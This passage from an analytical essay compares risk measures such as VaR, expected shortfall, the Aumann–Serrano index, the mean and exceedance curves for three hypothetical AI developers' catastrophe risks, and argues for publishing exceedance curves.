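| 99.9% ES of the loss | $1 trillion | $2.56 billion | $8.46 billion | $69.6 billion |
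| | $10 trillion | $2.56 billion | $8.67 billion | $128 billion |
| Aumann–Serrano index | $1 trillion | $40.6 billion | $73.5 billion | $121 billion |
| | $10 trillion | $341 billion | $676 billion | $1,310 billion |
| R | $1 trillion | $990 billion | $990 billion | $990 billion |
| | $10 trillion | $9,990 billion | $9,990 billion | $9,990 billion |

For all three developers, R is almost exactly the largest net loss, which is the cap minus the gain, because even C reaches the cap too rarely to raise R noticeably. The three values differ by far less than a cent. *The Foster-Hart Measure of Riskiness for General Gambles* also finds that R is close to the maximal loss for many gambles with a large number of possible outcomes.

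With a smaller gain, R can differ between C and the other two developers. If each developer gained only $100 million a year, R would be about $1.45 trillion for C and $999.9 billion for A and B. The values differ only because this smaller gain is close to C's mean loss.

The Aumann–Serrano index ranks the developers correctly, but it is very sensitive to the cap. Raising the cap tenfold raises A's index from $40.6 billion to $341 billion, although the change affects only losses that A has a 1-in-200-billion chance of causing each year.

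The mean changes more sensibly with the cap. A's and B's means barely change, while C's rises by 73%, so a reader who sees both versions learns that C's risk lies mostly in very large losses. A single mean would not show this because, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* points out, one value does not indicate whether many small losses or a few huge ones dominate the risk. With the $1 trillion cap, the part of the exceedance curve above $100 billion accounts for 46% of C's mean, about 5% of B's and almost none of A's.

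The mean can also make a catastrophic risk look small. C's mean loss of $79.5 million a year is less than a tenth of the damage from its smallest catastrophe. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which discusses the risk of a particle collider destroying the world, argues that risk-averse people should find a risk at least as unacceptable as a certain loss equal to its mean. By that argument, the mean is only a lower limit on how seriously risk-averse people should take C.

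### Reading the ranking from the curve

The exceedance probabilities in the first table rank the three developers correctly without a cap or a gain. This is almost true by definition, since first-order dominance compares exceedance curves at every loss size. If both axes are logarithmic, as TU Delft's *Risk Curve* describes, the three curves start at the same point and fall in straight lines, with C's the least steep.

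Reporting on one loss size is not enough, because the developers tie at $1 billion and a report on that size alone would be no more useful here than the 99% VaR.

Publishing the chances for a few well-spaced loss sizes tells readers much more, because an exceedance curve never rises as the loss gets larger. If C publishes a 1 in 8,000 chance of losing more than $100 billion and a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing more than $1 trillion, its chance of losing more than $300 billion must lie between the two. Above the largest published size, readers know only that the chance is no higher than the last figure.

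The gaps between the published loss sizes still leave some room for manipulation. If developers publish figures for $10 billion and $100 billion, a possible loss of $99 billion has the same effect on the report as one of $11 billion. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the sizes itself and requiring more of them.

### Changing the assumptions

In the next table, B's yearly chance of a catastrophe varies while its tail index stays at 1.5. The values of R use the $1 trillion cap and the $10 billion gain.

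| B's chance of a catastrophe | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | 0 | 0 | $1.59 billion |
| 99.9% VaR | 0 | $2.92 billion | $7.37 billion |
| 99.9% ES | $1.5 billion | $8.77 billion | $22.1 billion |
| Chance of more than $100 billion | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| R | $990 billion | $990 billion | $990 billion |

Every exceedance probability from $1 billion upwards changes in proportion to the chance of a catastrophe. VaR does not change in proportion to that chance, and it drops to zero when the chance is 1 − p or lower. R stays the same when the chance changes.

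The next table varies C's tail index, which affects different outputs. C's chance of a catastrophe stays at 0.5%, so its chance of at least $1 billion in damage stays at 1 in 200 and its 99% VaR stays at zero.

| C's tail index α | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than $10 billion | 1 in 800 | 1 in 1,260 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Chance of more than $100 billion | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
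| Chance of more than $1 trillion | 1 in 12,600 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 99.9% VaR | $14.6 billion | $7.48 billion | $5 billion | $3.82 billion |
| 99.9% ES | infinite | infinite | infinite | $22.9 billion |

The tail index matters more for larger losses. Lowering it by 0.1 raises the chance of a loss above $10 billion by 26%, but doubles the chance of one above $1 trillion. Two analysts who agree about how often catastrophes happen but disagree about their size would therefore publish curves that start together and separate as losses grow. A reader could see where they disagree, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* lists as an advantage of using numbers.

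### Is a curve too much to ask for?

The obvious objection to an exceedance curve is that it isn't a single number. Officials want a figure they can compare with a limit, and few people intuitively grasp the difference between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 200 million. Faugeras and Pagès accept that the curve gives the complete picture but still consider curves difficult to compare.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) takes the opposite view, that "a single number is not a big enough concept" to communicate risk and even one curve is too little. It proposes a family of curves to show how uncertain the analyst is. For C, this could mean publishing the columns for α = 0.6, 0.8 and 1 together. This view seems right in this example, because any single number that stays finite for all three developers without a cap either ties them or greatly understates the differences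 between them.

Curves can also cross, and then they don't show which risk is worse. Suppose B's chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, ten times C's. B would be more likely than C to cause any given loss up to about $27 billion, but less likely to cause any larger one. Kaplan and Garrick draw a similar pair of curves for two engineering designs and say that neither risk is clearly bigger. They would show decision makers the curves and ask whether the preferred design is worth its extra cost.

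Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, prefer to minimise expected disutility, meaning the average harm from accidents. This always gives a ranking when the averages are finite, but for B and C the ranking depends on the cap. If we measure harm in dollars, the mean annual losses are:

| Cap on losses | B, with a 5% chance | C, with a 0.5% chance |
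|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $147 million | $79.5 million |
| $10 trillion | $149 million | $138 million |
| $100 trillion | $150 million | $230 million |

With a single number, B looks worse under either of the first two caps and C looks worse under the third, so whoever chooses the cap decides how the two compare. The curves at least let readers see that the choice is between more frequent moderate catastrophes and a greater chance of enormous ones.

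Evans and Verlander also object that limit lines for these curves are inconsistent. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give a counterexample. One system kills 10 people once in 10 years and another kills 100 people once in 100 years. Each just touches a line that allows 1/n accidents a year with n or more deaths. If the lines were consistent, the two systems together would just touch the combined limit of 2/n, but they reach only 55% of it. This is a good reason not to use a published curve as a pass-or-fail test, but it is not an objection to publishing the curve.

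The most serious objection is that the far end rests on judgement. A's 1-in-200-million figure follows from the assumed tail, and nobody could check it against experience. It also leaves out anything the analysts failed to imagine, which is the main worry of Carpenter and colleagues. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding an "other" category for such scenarios and estimating its probability from the fact that none has happened yet, but that is weak evidence when the record is short.

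Suppose A adds a 0.1% yearly chance of an unimagined catastrophe and gives it C's tail.

| Developer A | Listed catastrophes only | With the "other" category |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least $1 billion | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 170 |
| 99.9% VaR | $1.71 billion | $2.20 billion |
| Chance of more than $100 billion | 1 in 200 million | about 1 in 40,000 |

The last figure rises about 5,000-fold, so it now depends almost entirely on a guess about events that nobody has described. A developer that left out the category would look far safer than an equally dangerous one that included it. The VaR changes much less, but only because it barely reflects losses of that size, so the danger would be just as uncertain if A published the VaR instead.

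Rough estimates can still be useful if they make analysts state their assumptions. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post, points out that probabilistic methods forced nuclear operators to write down previously implicit assumptions. The probabilities in the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* were contentious, but the study found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later began with such minor events.

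Developers would have to do considerably more than they do now to publish such curves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. A developer without an estimate for any point on the curve would have to start by estimating the chance of any catastrophe, which alone would not distinguish A from C.
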